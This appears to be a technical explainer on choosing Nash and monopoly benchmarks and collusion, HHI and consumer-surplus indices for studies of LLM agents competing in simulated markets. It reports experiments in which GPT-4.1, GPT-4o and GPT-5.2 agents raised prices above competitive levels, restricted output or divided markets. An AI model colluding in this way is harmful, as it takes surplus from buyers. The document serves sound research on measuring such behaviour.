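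If more than two firms move at the same time, their quantities may never converge. Liu and colleagues credit this result to Palander and to Theocharis, who found it independently in 1960. Each firm's best response falls by half a unit for each extra unit its rivals produce in total. If all n firms are one unit above their equilibrium quantity, each will be (n − 1)/2 units below it in the next period. The error therefore halves each period with two firms, stays the same size with three, and grows with four or more.

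In the linear market with a cost of 50, three firms produce 25 units each at the equilibrium. If they all start at 30, they alternate between 20 and 30 forever. Four firms produce 20 each at the equilibrium. If they all start at 22, they go to 17, 24.5, 13.25 and 30.1, and the swings keep widening until each firm produces 0 units in one period and 50 in the next. The price then alternates between 100 and 0.

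The swings stop growing there because no firm can produce a negative quantity. Liu and colleagues prove that with linear demand and constant marginal costs, which may differ between firms, simultaneous best responses always end either at a Nash equilibrium or in a two-period cycle.

This matters only if the method is extended beyond a duopoly. A researcher who adds firms to a linear market should keep updating them one at a time, as Lin and colleagues do. With four firms, the equilibrium still exists even if a method fails to find it. For the same reason, wild swings in a market with several LLM agents could occur even if each agent is playing a sensible best response to the last period.

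### Joint profit with unequal costs and capacity limits

To find the monopoly outcome, Lin and colleagues add up both firms' profits on both products and use the same optimiser to choose all four quantities at once, without iterating between the firms. Each firm keeps its own costs and capacity, so the "monopolist" is a joint owner of two separate factories rather than a single firm that can make everything at the lower cost.

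If unit costs are constant but unequal, the joint owner moves production to the low-cost firm. With unit costs of 40 and 50, each unit moved saves 10 without changing the price. The high-cost firm therefore produces nothing unless the low-cost firm runs out of capacity.

Even then, the joint owner may leave the high-cost firm idle. One more unit adds 100 − Q to the two firms' combined revenue. Suppose the low-cost firm can make at most 55 units. At that output, an extra unit adds only 45 in revenue, less than the 50 it would cost the high-cost firm to make, so the owner should stop at 55. If the low-cost firm can make only 45 units, an extra unit adds 55, and the high-cost firm should make 5 units, which raises joint profit from 1,687.50 to 1,700.

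The plan that maximizes joint profit may leave one firm worse off. In a single market with costs of 40 and 50, the high-cost firm earns 355.6 at the Nash equilibrium and nothing at the monopoly outcome. The low-cost firm earns 711.1 more at the monopoly outcome, more than enough to compensate its rival, but the agents in these experiments cannot pay each other. In such a market, the monopoly outcome is a poor prediction of what two self-interested firms would agree on, although it is still the upper limit on their joint profit.

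Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the firms opposite costs on the two products. The monopoly outcome is then complete market division, in which each firm gives up the product it makes at a higher cost and has the other to itself. Each firm earns 1,800, compared with 1,444.4 from both products at the Nash equilibrium, so both gain equally without any payment between them.

Part of that gain comes from lower costs rather than from reduced competition. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 26.7 units at a cost of 50 each that its rival could make for 40 each, so the two firms together waste 533.3 per period on the two products. Market division removes this waste, but buyers still lose because it also raises the price from 63.3 to 70.

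When both firms have a cost of 50 for both products, many divisions of output maximise joint profit. Any split that yields 50 units of each product in total earns 2,500, whether the firms share each product equally or each take one product. The optimiser returns only one of these splits, so in this case total output and price are sound monopoly benchmarks, but the individual firms' quantities are not. If two agents divide the market when their costs are equal, the higher monopoly profit cannot by itself explain why they chose that split over any other.

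### A market without a monopoly optimum

The Cournot–Nash and monopoly outcomes do not always both exist. Deshpande and Jacobson use a constant-elasticity demand curve, on which a given percentage change in output always changes the price by the same percentage. For two firms, their settings give

price = 300/Q.

They also set up the market in the opposite order from Lin and colleagues, first choosing an equilibrium of 150 units per firm at a price of 1 and then working out which marginal cost makes 150 the best response to 150. That marginal cost is 0.5, which a firm has if it invests the maximum of 15 in lowering its costs. A firm that invests nothing has a marginal cost of 1. At the equilibrium, each firm's profit is 75 before subtracting its investment and 60 after.

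Best responses converge even faster here than in the linear market. With full investment, a firm's best response to r units is √(600r) − r. This curve is flat around 150 units, so a small change in the rival's output hardly changes the best response. If both firms start at 75, they move to 137.1 and then to 149.7. Deshpande and Jacobson found similarly fast convergence when they computed what would happen if both firms switched to best responses from every state their pairs of LLM agents had reached. On average, output came within 1% of the equilibrium in three rounds. They take this as evidence that the agents held back output deliberately, but it shows only that a firm can easily reach the equilibrium if it can compute its best response. The LLM agents did not know the demand equation, so the check does not rule out that they failed to find the equilibrium.

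The monopoly outcome is another matter. The revenue of the two firms together is the price times Q, which is always 300. A joint owner who cuts output therefore loses no revenue and saves on costs, and this is true at every level of output. The table below assumes that both firms make the same quantity and choose the most profitable investment. (Below 60 units per firm, the full investment no longer pays for itself.)

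| Output of each firm | Price | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (Nash equilibrium) | 1 | 120 |
| 75 | 2 | 195 |
| 30 | 5 | 247.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 294.1 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 299.0 |

As the firms cut output, their joint profit approaches 300 but never reaches it. Halving any positive output would raise profit, but producing nothing brings in no revenue. The market therefore has no monopoly price or output. A Nash equilibrium still exists because a single firm's revenue is not fixed. As long as its rival produces something, a firm that produces more gets a larger share of the 300.

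Deshpande and Jacobson do not claim to have a monopoly benchmark. They express all their results relative to the Nash equilibrium, which is enough to show that prices are supracompetitive but not how close their agents came to full collusion. A collusion index for price or output is undefined in this market because its upper end requires a monopoly value.

Other constant-elasticity curves do have a monopoly optimum. If the price is A × Q^ε, total revenue is A × Q^(1+ε). When ε is between −1 and 0, cutting output lowers revenue, and profit is highest when the price equals the marginal cost divided by 1 + ε. With ε = −0.5, for example, the monopoly price is twice the marginal cost. Deshpande and Jacobson chose ε = −1, which makes the denominator in this formula zero.

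A price ceiling would also create an optimum, but always at the ceiling, so the researcher's choice of ceiling would determine the monopoly benchmark. If no buyer would pay more than 10, the joint owner would sell 30 units at 10. If the ceiling were 20, the joint owner would sell 15 units at 20.

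## Which Nash benchmark fits a price-setting game

The Cournot–Nash outcome is the competitive benchmark when firms choose quantities. When they choose prices, as in the experiments of Fish and colleagues, the benchmark is the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium. With the same demand and costs, the Bertrand–Nash price can be far below the Cournot–Nash price, so a researcher who uses the Cournot–Nash benchmark in a price-setting game can miss collusion.

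### Identical products

Take the linear market again, with a marginal cost of 50 for both firms, but let each firm name a price. Rearranging price = 100 − Q/2 gives the amount that buyers take at a price p:

Q = 200 − 2p.

The products are identical, so everyone buys from the cheaper firm, and the firms split the sales equally if their prices are the same.

Suppose both firms charge 70. Buyers take 60 units, so each firm sells 30 and earns 600. If one firm charges 69 instead, it sells all 62 units that buyers want at that price and earns 1,178, while its rival sells nothing. The rival then has the same reason to charge 68. Undercutting pays at any price noticeably above 50, and below 50 a firm loses money on every unit. In the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium both firms therefore charge 50 and earn nothing. (If prices must be in whole cents, 50.01 each is an equilibrium too.)

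A firm that takes its rival's price as given can win every customer with a tiny cut, so price-setting firms undercut each other until price falls to marginal cost. In Cournot competition, each firm takes its rival's quantity as fixed, so expanding takes no sales from the rival, and firms stop expanding while price is still far above marginal cost.

| | Price | Total output | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
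| **Bertrand–Nash** | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| **Cournot–Nash** | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1,111.1 |
| **Monopoly** | 75 | 50 | 1,250 |

Suppose that two LLM agents, each choosing a price, settle at 66.7. On a scale from Nash (0) to monopoly (1), they score 0 against the Cournot–Nash benchmark, and the market looks fully competitive. Against the Bertrand–Nash benchmark, they score 16.7/25 = 0.67 on price and 1,111.1/1,250 = 0.89 on profit. The Cournot–Nash benchmark is even more misleading at a price of 60, where the price score is 0.4 against Bertrand–Nash but −0.8 against Cournot–Nash. Agents that charge 10 above cost would then appear to compete more fiercely than the theory predicts.

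The Cournot–Nash benchmark can also make competing firms appear to collude. *Differentiated duopoly with asymmetric costs* (Zanchettin, 2003) finds that total profit is higher under price competition than under quantity competition if the firms' costs differ enough or their products are similar enough. Suppose that in the linear market one firm has a unit cost of 40 and the other 60. Under price competition, the low-cost firm charges just under 60, sells 80 units and earns almost 1,600, while its rival sells nothing. Under Cournot competition, the high-cost firm keeps part of the market, and the two firms together earn only 1,511. The monopoly profit is 1,800. Price-setting firms in their competitive equilibrium would therefore score 0.31 on profit against the Cournot–Nash benchmark.

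### When firms choose capacity before price

Some markets with posted prices have a Cournot outcome. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, study a two-stage game. The firms first build capacity simultaneously, and each learns how much the other has built. They then set prices, and neither can sell more than its capacity. The only equilibrium outcome is the Cournot one.

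In the linear market, suppose a firm pays 50 to build each unit of capacity and nothing to produce. Each firm builds 33.3 units and then charges 66.7. Neither gains by undercutting, because a firm at full capacity has nothing more to sell. Neither gains by raising its price, because it would sell fewer units. Once the building costs are spent, a firm whose rival sells 33.3 units would like to sell 83.3, so it doesn't want to sell fewer than the 33.3 it has. Building more capacity would lower the price that both firms later charge. A firm with 40 units, for example, would earn 533 instead of 556.

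The result depends on several conditions:

- Each firm commits to its capacity and sees its rival's before it names a price.
- An extra unit of capacity costs something. If capacity is free, there is also an equilibrium in which each firm builds enough to serve the whole market and the price falls to zero.
- The demand curve is a straight line or bends outwards from the origin (in mathematical terms, it is concave), and the cost of extra capacity does not fall as a firm builds more.
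- When the cheaper firm cannot serve everyone, the buyers who value the product most get its units. Economists call this efficient rationing.

Kreps and Scheinkman show that if both capacity and production are costly, the outcome is the Cournot equilibrium for the two costs added together. The cost of capacity can be small, so a market can have a Cournot outcome even when it looks like Bertrand competition because firms pay almost all their costs after they see demand.

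The main objection concerns rationing. In *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, Davidson and Deneckere (1986) conclude that the Cournot outcome is unlikely in such markets. They find that competition tends to be stronger than the Cournot model predicts, and that firms tend to differ in size and price. In *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield the Cournot outcome*, Moreno and Ubeda (2006) say Davidson and Deneckere showed that efficient rationing is crucial to the original result.

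An example with cheaper capacity shows why. If a unit of capacity costs 10, the Cournot quantities are 60 units each, the price is 40 and each firm takes in 2,400. Suppose one firm considers raising its price to 50, at which buyers want 100 units in total. Under efficient rationing, its rival's 60 units go to the buyers who value the product most. The firm would sell only 40 units and take in 2,000, so it stays at 40. Under proportional rationing, the rival's units go to a random half of the buyers. The other half want 50 units at a price of 50, so the firm takes in 2,500 by raising its price, and 40 is no longer an equilibrium. De Francesco notes that the firms may randomise their prices in such cases.

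The objection has less force when capacity costs 50. Even under proportional rationing, a firm that raised its price from 66.7 to 70 would take in 2,100 instead of 2,222. Demand in this market is elastic at any price above 50, so a higher price reduces total revenue. *Elastic demand, sunk costs and the Kreps-Scheinkman extension of the Cournot model* shows more generally that if demand is elastic at every price and the firms pay all their costs in the first stage, the Cournot outcome survives under efficient rationing, proportional rationing and anything in between.

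Firms can also be only partly committed to their capacities. In *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes*, Boccard and Wauthy (2000) let firms produce beyond capacity at an extra cost per unit. They conclude that the outcome is Cournot if this cost is at least the Cournot price, and that as the cost falls below that, the price falls towards the Bertrand level. Boccard and Wauthy (2004) corrected the proofs, but the conclusion holds in the linear market. If capacity costs 50 per unit and exceeding it costs 60 per unit, it is an equilibrium for each firm to build 40 units and charge 60. A firm that built less could not push the price above 60, because its rival would produce beyond capacity to meet the demand.

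The Cournot result extends to some other models but not all. Yin and Ng (1997), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, find a similar result for products that differ somewhat. Moreno and Ubeda need no rationing rule, because each firm names only the lowest price it would accept and all firms then sell at the market-clearing price. In their model, which uses the Spanish wholesale electricity market as its example, every equilibrium without randomised prices is a Cournot outcome. But Burguet and Sákovics (2016), in *Bertrand and the long run*, let firms offer each buyer a personal price, which also removes the need for a rationing rule, and find more competition than in the Cournot model.

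In a simulation, the program fixes the order of decisions and what each firm can sell, so the researcher doesn't have to settle this debate. Kreps and Scheinkman wrote that "it is witless to argue in the abstract whether Cournot or Bertrand was correct". Cournot–Nash is a defensible benchmark for price-setting agents if they choose and pay for their capacities before setting prices. If the program gives them fixed capacities instead, those capacities determine the benchmark. For example, if each firm can sell up to 40 units, production is free and rationing is efficient, the competitive price in the linear market is 60, whatever the capacity originally cost.

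The market in Fish and colleagues' study has no capacity stage. A firm can supply everyone who wants to buy at its price, at the same cost per unit, so the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium is the correct benchmark.

### The logit market

Most studies of LLM pricing agents avoid identical products. If products were identical, undercutting the rival by one cent would win the whole market, which is unrealistic for most goods. Fish and colleagues use the logit demand model of Calvano and colleagues, as does *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026). In this model, a price cut attracts some of the rival's customers and some people who would otherwise buy nothing.

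Each product has a quality of 2 and costs 1 to make. A third number, 0.25, measures differentiation, or how much buyers' tastes differ between the products. For each firm, calculate a weight from its price:

w = e^((2 − p)/0.25).

Firm 1's share of all potential buyers is then

s₁ = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1).

The 1 in the denominator is the weight of buying nothing. If both firms charge 1.50, each weight is about 7.39, each firm sells to 46.8% of potential buyers, and 6.3% buy nothing. Fish and colleagues multiply the shares by 100 so that the agents see sales such as 46.8 units. This scaling does not affect the equilibrium prices.

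To find the Bertrand–Nash price, consider a small price rise by one firm. It gains the extra amount on each of its s sales. It also loses buyers, at a rate of s(1 − s)/0.25 per unit of price, and each lost buyer costs it the margin p − c, where c is the marginal cost. At the best response the gain equals the loss:

s = (p − c) × s(1 − s)/0.25,

which simplifies to

p = c + 0.25/(1 − s).

A firm with a larger share charges a higher margin, because it has more existing buyers from whom to collect the higher price.

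A joint owner of both firms loses less from a price rise, because some of the buyers who leave one product switch to the other. They do so at a rate of s × s/0.25 when the two shares are equal, and each still brings in the margin. The owner therefore loses buyers at a rate of only s(1 − 2s)/0.25, and the condition becomes

p = c + 0.25/(1 − 2s).

In both conditions the share s depends on the price, so neither gives the price directly. Repeated substitution works well for the Nash price. If both firms start at 1.50, s is 0.468 and the condition gives a price of 1.470. At that price s is 0.472, which gives a new price of 1.473. Further rounds barely change it.

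The same procedure fails for the monopoly price, because the share who buy nothing changes sharply as both prices rise. Starting from 1.90, the substitution gives 1.996, then 1.758, and the swings keep growing. It is safer to search between two prices. The right-hand side of the condition is 1.996 at a price of 1.90, which is above the price tried, and 1.861 at a price of 1.95, which is below it. The solution therefore lies between 1.90 and 1.95, and repeatedly halving that interval leads to 1.925. A program can also maximise joint profit directly, as Lin and colleagues did in their quantity market.

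For comparison, the table includes the Cournot–Nash outcome for the same market. In the Cournot version, each firm chooses a quantity, and prices adjust until buyers take exactly those quantities.

| | Price | Share of each firm | Buy nothing | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bertrand–Nash** | 1.473 | 47.1% | 5.7% | 0.223 |
| **Cournot–Nash** | 1.802 | 40.8% | 18.5% | 0.327 |
| **Monopoly** | 1.925 | 36.5% | 27.0% | 0.337 |

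The Cournot–Nash price is high because a firm that takes its rival's sales as given can gain customers only from people who buy nothing. The price satisfies p = c + 0.25(1 − s)/(1 − 2s). Two agents charging 1.802 would score 0 against this benchmark, but 0.73 on price and 0.91 on profit against Bertrand–Nash.

Fish and colleagues recorded an average price of 1.689 under their original prompt, which is almost halfway from the Bertrand–Nash price to the monopoly price. The same price scores −0.92 when measured from the Cournot–Nash price, so using that benchmark would have led to the wrong conclusion that prices were below the competitive level rather than above it.

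The correct upper benchmark for a duopoly is the joint monopoly price of 1.925, not the 1.802 that a model should find when researchers test it as a monopolist. In that test, the firm sells one product with no rival, so it too can draw customers only from people who buy nothing. Fish and colleagues point out that the joint monopoly price is higher because an owner of both products takes into account the sales that a price cut on one takes from the other.

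The size of these gaps depends on the differentiation parameter. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.25, the products would be nearly identical and the Bertrand–Nash price would fall to 1.10. A price of 1.473 would then be well above the competitive level. Two pricing studies with different differentiation parameters can therefore report the same price and correctly reach different conclusions about whether it is competitive.

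### Which way a best response moves

If both firms in the logit market charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each earns 0.337. A firm that switches to its best response, 1.662, earns 0.412 and cuts its rival's profit to 0.201. If both firms start at 1.925 and repeatedly choose the best response to the other's last price, their prices fall to 1.662, 1.555, 1.508 and then 1.488, approaching the Nash price of 1.473.

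Prices in this sequence fall steadily, whereas the quantities in the linear Cournot market alternated above and below the equilibrium. Economists describe this difference by calling choices strategic complements if a firm's best response rises when its rival's choice rises, and strategic substitutes if the best response falls.

Quantities in the linear market are strategic substitutes, because a rival's extra output lowers the price and makes another unit less profitable. Kreps and Scheinkman prove that a firm's best response to a rival's increase in output is to cut its own output by a smaller amount, for any concave demand curve and any marginal cost that does not fall with output.

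Prices in the logit market are strategic complements, so a firm's best response to a rival's price cut is to lower its own price. The rival's cut takes some of the firm's buyers, and with a smaller share the firm has less to lose by accepting a lower margin. If the rival cuts its price by 10%, from 1.925 to 1.7325, the best response falls from 1.662 to 1.585, a drop of about 0.40 for each unit of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu report a range from 0.36 to 0.44 for rival prices between the Nash and monopoly levels. With identical products, the best response follows almost the whole cut, since a firm must stay just below its rival's price to sell anything. A firm may therefore follow a price cut without intending to punish its rival, which matters for tests of enforcement.

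Quantities are not always substitutes, however. In the constant-elasticity market of Deshpande and Jacobson, where price = 300/Q, the demand curve is not concave, so the proof does not apply. The best response is 137.1 units when the rival makes 75 and 144.9 when the rival makes 100. It keeps rising until the rival makes the Nash quantity of 150, then falls. So while both agents in that market produce less than 150 units, one that only maximises its current profit would respond to its rival's expansion by expanding too.

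## Scoring collusion from quantities, prices, profits and consumer surplus

Once a researcher has the Nash and monopoly benchmarks, the obvious way to score a market is to ask how far it has moved from one towards the other. The collusion index does this:

collusion index = (observed − Nash) / (monopoly − Nash).

The index is 0 at the Nash equilibrium, 1 at the monopoly outcome and negative if the firms compete harder than at Nash. Researchers can compute it from total output, price or profit, as long as all the terms use the same measure. Because the index has no units, runs in dollars and runs in tens of dollars are comparable. Tran and Yu also use it for traders in a simulated financial market, replacing output with the aggressiveness of the traders' orders.

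### Three plays of the symmetric market

Take the linear market with a cost of 50 for both firms, and suppose they make 55 units between them. The price is 72.5 and their joint profit is 22.5 × 55 = 1,237.5. The three versions of the index are:

- output: (55 − 66.7)/(50 − 66.7) = 0.70
- price: (72.5 − 66.7)/(75 − 66.7) = 0.70
- profit: (1,237.5 − 1,111.1)/(1,250 − 1,111.1) = 0.91

Lin and colleagues use the consumer surplus ratio (CSR) to measure what buyers lose, which the measures above do not capture. It is consumer surplus in the observed market divided by consumer surplus at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. With a straight demand line, consumer surplus is the area of a triangle, ½ × (100 − price) × Q. In this market that equals Q²/4, so the CSR at 55 units is (55/66.7)² = 0.68. Buyers have lost about a third of the surplus they would get if the firms competed.

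The table adds plays with total outputs of 60 and 40.

| Total output | Price | Joint profit | Output or price index | Profit index | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7 (Nash) | 66.7 | 1,111.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 70 | 1,200 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 55 | 72.5 | 1,237.5 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 50 (monopoly) | 75 | 1,250 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 80 | 1,200 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The firms earn the same profit at 60 units as at 40, so the profit index is 0.64 for both. Buyers are much worse off at 40 units, where the CSR is 0.36, compared with 0.81 at 60 units. A researcher who reported only profit could not distinguish the mild restriction of output from the drastic one.

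The price index separates the two cases. A value of 1.60 means that the firms have raised the price above the monopoly level, and it should not be read as exceptionally strong collusion. When they cut output from 50 to 40, the price rises by 5, which brings in an extra 200 on the units they still sell, but they lose 250 by giving up 10 units that each earned a margin of 25. Both firms could earn more by producing more, so a cartel that knew the demand equation would not choose this output. A price index above 1 therefore suggests that the agents have misjudged demand.

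Tran and Yu found an extreme case among untrained small models. Two agents running on Qwen3-0.6B had a price index of 13.1 and earned 13% of the Nash profit.

In the symmetric market, the profit index follows directly from the output index x:

profit index = 1 − (1 − x)².

The curve is flat near the top. Any output between 45 and 55 gives a profit index of at least 0.91, so a high index is weak evidence of how precisely the firms hit the monopoly output. The curve is steep lower down, where a modest cut in output yields a large share of the extra profit.

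Output and price give the same index here only because demand is linear. Suppose both firms in the logit market charge 1.689, the average price that Fish and colleagues recorded under their original prompt. The price index is then 0.48, the output index 0.32 and the profit index 0.68. All three are correct, so researchers who report a collusion index have to state whether it is based on price, output or profit.

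The same profit index can represent different profit gains, depending on the gap between the Nash and monopoly benchmarks. Monopoly profit is only 12.5% above joint Nash profit in the symmetric linear market, but about 51% above it in the logit market. An index of 0.64 therefore means 8% more profit than at Nash in the linear market and about a third more in the logit market. A small gap also makes the index more sensitive to noise. A change in profit equal to 1% of the Nash level moves the index by 0.08 in the linear market and by 0.02 in the logit market. Reporting the profits alongside the index is safer.

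Averaging output over periods can also mislead. Suppose total output alternates between 50 and 83.3. Average output is then 66.7, which gives an output index of 0, the Cournot–Nash benchmark. But the firms earn 1,250 in one period and 694 in the next, and their average profit gives an index of −1. The average CSR is 1.06, because buyers gain more in the high-output periods than they lose in the others. Researchers should therefore calculate profits and consumer surplus for each period and then average them, rather than calculate them from average output.

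### Market shares and market division

So far it has not mattered which firm makes the output. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures exactly that. It is the sum of the squared market shares, and if one of two firms has a share s, it equals

HHI = s² + (1 − s)² = 0.5 + 2(s − 0.5)².

In a duopoly, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) runs from 0.5 for equal shares to 1 for a single seller. Lin and colleagues note that economists usually call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.25. Every duopoly is above that threshold, so the only useful comparison is with the HHI at the Nash equilibrium.

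The HHI depends only on market shares. If two firms with equal costs make 25 units each, they earn the full monopoly profit, but their HHI is 0.5, the same as at the Nash equilibrium. The HHI therefore misses this simplest form of collusion, though it does detect market division.

The table below gives scores for four ways the firms could behave in Lin and colleagues' two-product market with opposite costs of 40 and 50, assuming that the firms mirror each other. The figures are for one product.

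| | Nash | Divided, same output | Divided, monopoly output | 80 units and 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total output** | 73.3 | 73.3 | 60 | 85 |
| **Price** | 63.3 | 63.3 | 70 | 57.5 |
| **HHI** | 0.54 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| **CSR** | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| **Price index** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.88 |
| **Profit index** | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.02 |
| **Change in total surplus** | 0 | +10% | −3% | +16% |

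Total surplus is what buyers and firms gain together. Under full market division at the monopoly output, buyers lose a third of their surplus, but total surplus falls by only about 3% because lower production costs offset most of the loss from reduced output. The firms make 13.3 fewer units, which buyers valued at 66.7 on average and which the low-cost firm could have made for 40 each, so 355.6 of surplus is lost. But dividing the market also ends production at the higher cost, which saves 266.7. The symmetric market has no such saving, and moving from Nash to monopoly reduces total surplus by 16%.

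Although the overall loss is small, market division leaves buyers worse off by 444.4 per product while the firms gain 355.6. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose gains count, and a competition authority that cares mainly about buyers should look at the CSR.

When costs differ, a high profit index can mostly reflect efficient production. In the second column, the firms divide the products between them but keep total output at the Nash level, so the price does not rise and buyers lose nothing. The profit index is still 0.75, because each unit now comes from the firm that can make it at lower cost.

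The last column is based on a result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who report that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents in this market often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms specialised in different products in this way, the HHI would be close to its monopoly level, but buyers would be a third better off than under Cournot–Nash competition and the firms would earn slightly less. Such specialisation should therefore be called harmful to buyers only if the CSR is below 1.

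In the GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues present as textbook collusion, the HHI was 1.0 and the CSR was about 0.726. If output was steady and the same for both products, that CSR corresponds to 62.5 units of each at a price of 68.8, which gives a price index of 0.81 and a profit index of 0.99. The firms restricted output as well as specialising, so this run is not one of the harmless cases.

Lin and colleagues add up consumer surplus over both products before taking the ratio. That gives the right total for buyers, but it can hide a high price for one product behind a low price for the other. Suppose the firms make 90 units of A and 50 of B. The price of B is then 75, above its monopoly price of 70, yet the combined CSR is 0.99. Reporting each product separately would show this and takes no extra effort.

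The same CSR can also correspond to different degrees of collusion in different markets. When the firms' costs are 40 and 50, full collusion gives a CSR of 0.67. When their costs are equal, full collusion gives 0.56, and a CSR of 0.67 corresponds to an output index of only 0.73. The collusion index is therefore a better measure of how close the firms came to monopoly, though the CSR is better for judging how much buyers lost.

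Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues take a different route and divide the excess over Nash by the Nash value itself:

HHI excess = (observed HHI − Nash HHI) / Nash HHI.

This makes 0 the competitive level, but the top of the scale depends on costs. Complete market division has an excess of 0.86 with costs of 40 and 50, and an excess of 1 when costs are equal. The study also calculates an excess ratio for specialisation, which it measures by the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a firm's output across products divided by its average. At the Nash equilibrium with unequal costs, a firm makes 46.7 units of one product and 26.7 of the other, so the CV is 0.27. If it makes only one product, the CV is 1, an excess of 2.67. With equal costs, each firm makes the same amount of both products at Nash, so the CV is 0 and the excess ratio is undefined. The study uses both excess ratios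 in the tier scale that summarises its runs.

### When one firm gains and the other does not

Joint profit does not show how unequally the firms split it. In the symmetric market, suppose one firm makes 40 units and the other makes 10. Total output is 50, so every index based on totals equals 1. But the larger firm earns 1,000 and the smaller earns 250, less than the 555.6 it would earn under Cournot competition. The smaller firm has no reason to accept this, since its best response to a rival making 40 units is to make 30.

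Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, define an index for Cournot markets that starts from the worst-off firm instead. For two firms it is

(lowest profit of either firm − smallest Nash profit) / (half the maximum joint profit − smallest Nash profit).

For the split of 40 and 10 this gives (250 − 555.6)/(625 − 555.6) = −4.4, where the index on average profit gives 1.

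They measure the worst-off firm's profit because of how firms learn in their model. Firms test their beliefs about their rivals' strategies, and a firm that expects a high profit is less likely to experiment once its beliefs pass the test. The worst-off firm is therefore the most likely to upset an existing arrangement. Over time, learning settles on approximate equilibria in which that firm does as well as possible.

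The index works well for symmetric firms but less well when costs differ. For a single product with costs of 40 and 50, the lower Nash profit is 355.6 and half the maximum joint profit is 900. The high-cost firm earns nothing at the monopoly outcome, so the index is −0.65 even though joint profit is at its highest. An index of 1 would require both firms to earn 900, which is impossible unless one pays the other. If they hold their quantities constant, the most both can earn is about 732 each, for an index of 0.69.

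Even that overstates what they could plausibly agree on. At 732, the low-cost firm earns much less than the 1,088.9 it would earn by competing. If it insists on at least its Nash profit, and quantities are again steady, the index cannot exceed about 0.24. A positive index means that the worst-off firm earns more than the smallest Nash profit, but a firm may still earn less than its own Nash profit. Dividing each firm's profit by its own Nash profit is less elegant but easier to interpret.

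Wang and Wu also use discounted profits, which they multiply by 1 − δ to get a per-period figure. The discount factor of LLM agents is unknown, so the simplest substitute is a plain average of profits over the scored periods.

LLM agents do sometimes produce unequal outcomes. Tran and Yu used the set-up of Fish and colleagues to run eight markets of 100 periods each, with GPT-5.2 running both firms. In one market, the firms ended with price indices of 0.70 and 2.60. The logit formula implies that the lower-priced firm then earned about 2.4 times its Nash profit and the higher-priced firm about a sixth of its own. The second agent had probably priced itself out of the market, although the firms' average profit, at 1.29 times the Nash level, would look like moderately successful collusion if it were the only measure reported.

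### Which periods to score

Tran and Yu score only the second half of each run to exclude most of the early exploration. The table shows their eight GPT-5.2 runs.

| Run | Price index, periods 51–100 | Price index of each firm, last 10 periods | Average profit relative to Nash, periods 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.40 and 2.40 | 0.61 |
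| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.21 and 0.22 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1.68 | 0.70 and 2.60 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 2.32 | 1.71 and 2.06 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 and 0.88 | 1.50 |

In run 1, the conclusion depends on which periods are used. Over the second half, the price is well above the monopoly level, but by the last ten periods it is about halfway between Nash and monopoly, and it was still falling when the run ended. Across all eight runs, the average price index is 1.23 over the second half and would be 1.08 over the last ten periods.

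No window is right for every market. A long one includes leftover exploration, and a short one may catch a temporary episode such as a price war. The length matters less than whether the researcher fixes the window before seeing the results and checks whether prices had settled. Tran and Yu report for how many periods at the end of a run both prices stayed within two cents of each other and of their final level. This was 72 periods in run 4, 92 in run 8, and none in runs 1 and 7.

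### Periods within a run are not independent

The 50 prices from a 50-period run contain far less information than 50 independent observations. Each agent sees the recent history and its own notes, so its choice tends to resemble its last one, a pattern called autocorrelation. If the correlation between neighbouring periods is 0.8 and fades geometrically, 50 periods give about as much information about the long-run average as five or six independent observations. A standard test that ignores autocorrelation will greatly overstate the certainty of its results.

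Lin and colleagues deal with the problem through a circular block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive periods instead of single ones:

1. Join the end of the 50-period series to its beginning, so that period 50 is followed by period 1.
2. Pick a random starting period and copy that period and the next six. This is one block of 7.
3. Repeat until the blocks fill 50 periods, and cut off any surplus.
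4. Compute the average HHI of this artificial series.
5. Do all this 10,000 times and look at how much the averages vary.

Periods within a block keep their original order, so the artificial series preserve most of the short-term dependence. Lin and colleagues used these series to test, at the 5% level, whether a run's average HHI was above the Nash value, and did the same kind of test for the CSR. They report that both results were statistically significant.

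That test is much too easy to pass for the HHI in the equal-cost market, because the Nash value there, 0.5, is also the lowest value that two firms can produce. Suppose the firms swap places every period, one making 40 units and the other 26.7. Total output and price are exactly at the Nash level, but the HHI is 0.52 in every period, so all 10,000 averages are above 0.5. The difference would be statistically significant even though the firms have not divided the market. Such small fluctuations cannot produce an HHI close to 1, so the evidence of market division is the size of the HHI, and the significance test adds little. The test on the CSR does not have this flaw, because the CSR can be above or below 1.

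The method has two further limits. It assumes that the market behaves in much the same way throughout the run, which is false if the agents spend the first 20 periods finding out what sells. It also uses blocks of 7 periods, which break up any dependence that lasts longer. An agent can use its notes to follow a plan for much longer than that, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with longer blocks.

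### The run as the unit of replication

To learn how a model usually behaves, a researcher has to restart the market several times and treat each run's score as one observation, because resampling a single run cannot show how another run would turn out. The two firms in a run are not separate observations, because each reacts to the other, and neither are the two products. Lin and colleagues made five runs for each combination of temperature and costs, so they have five observations per setting, regardless of how many periods they simulated.

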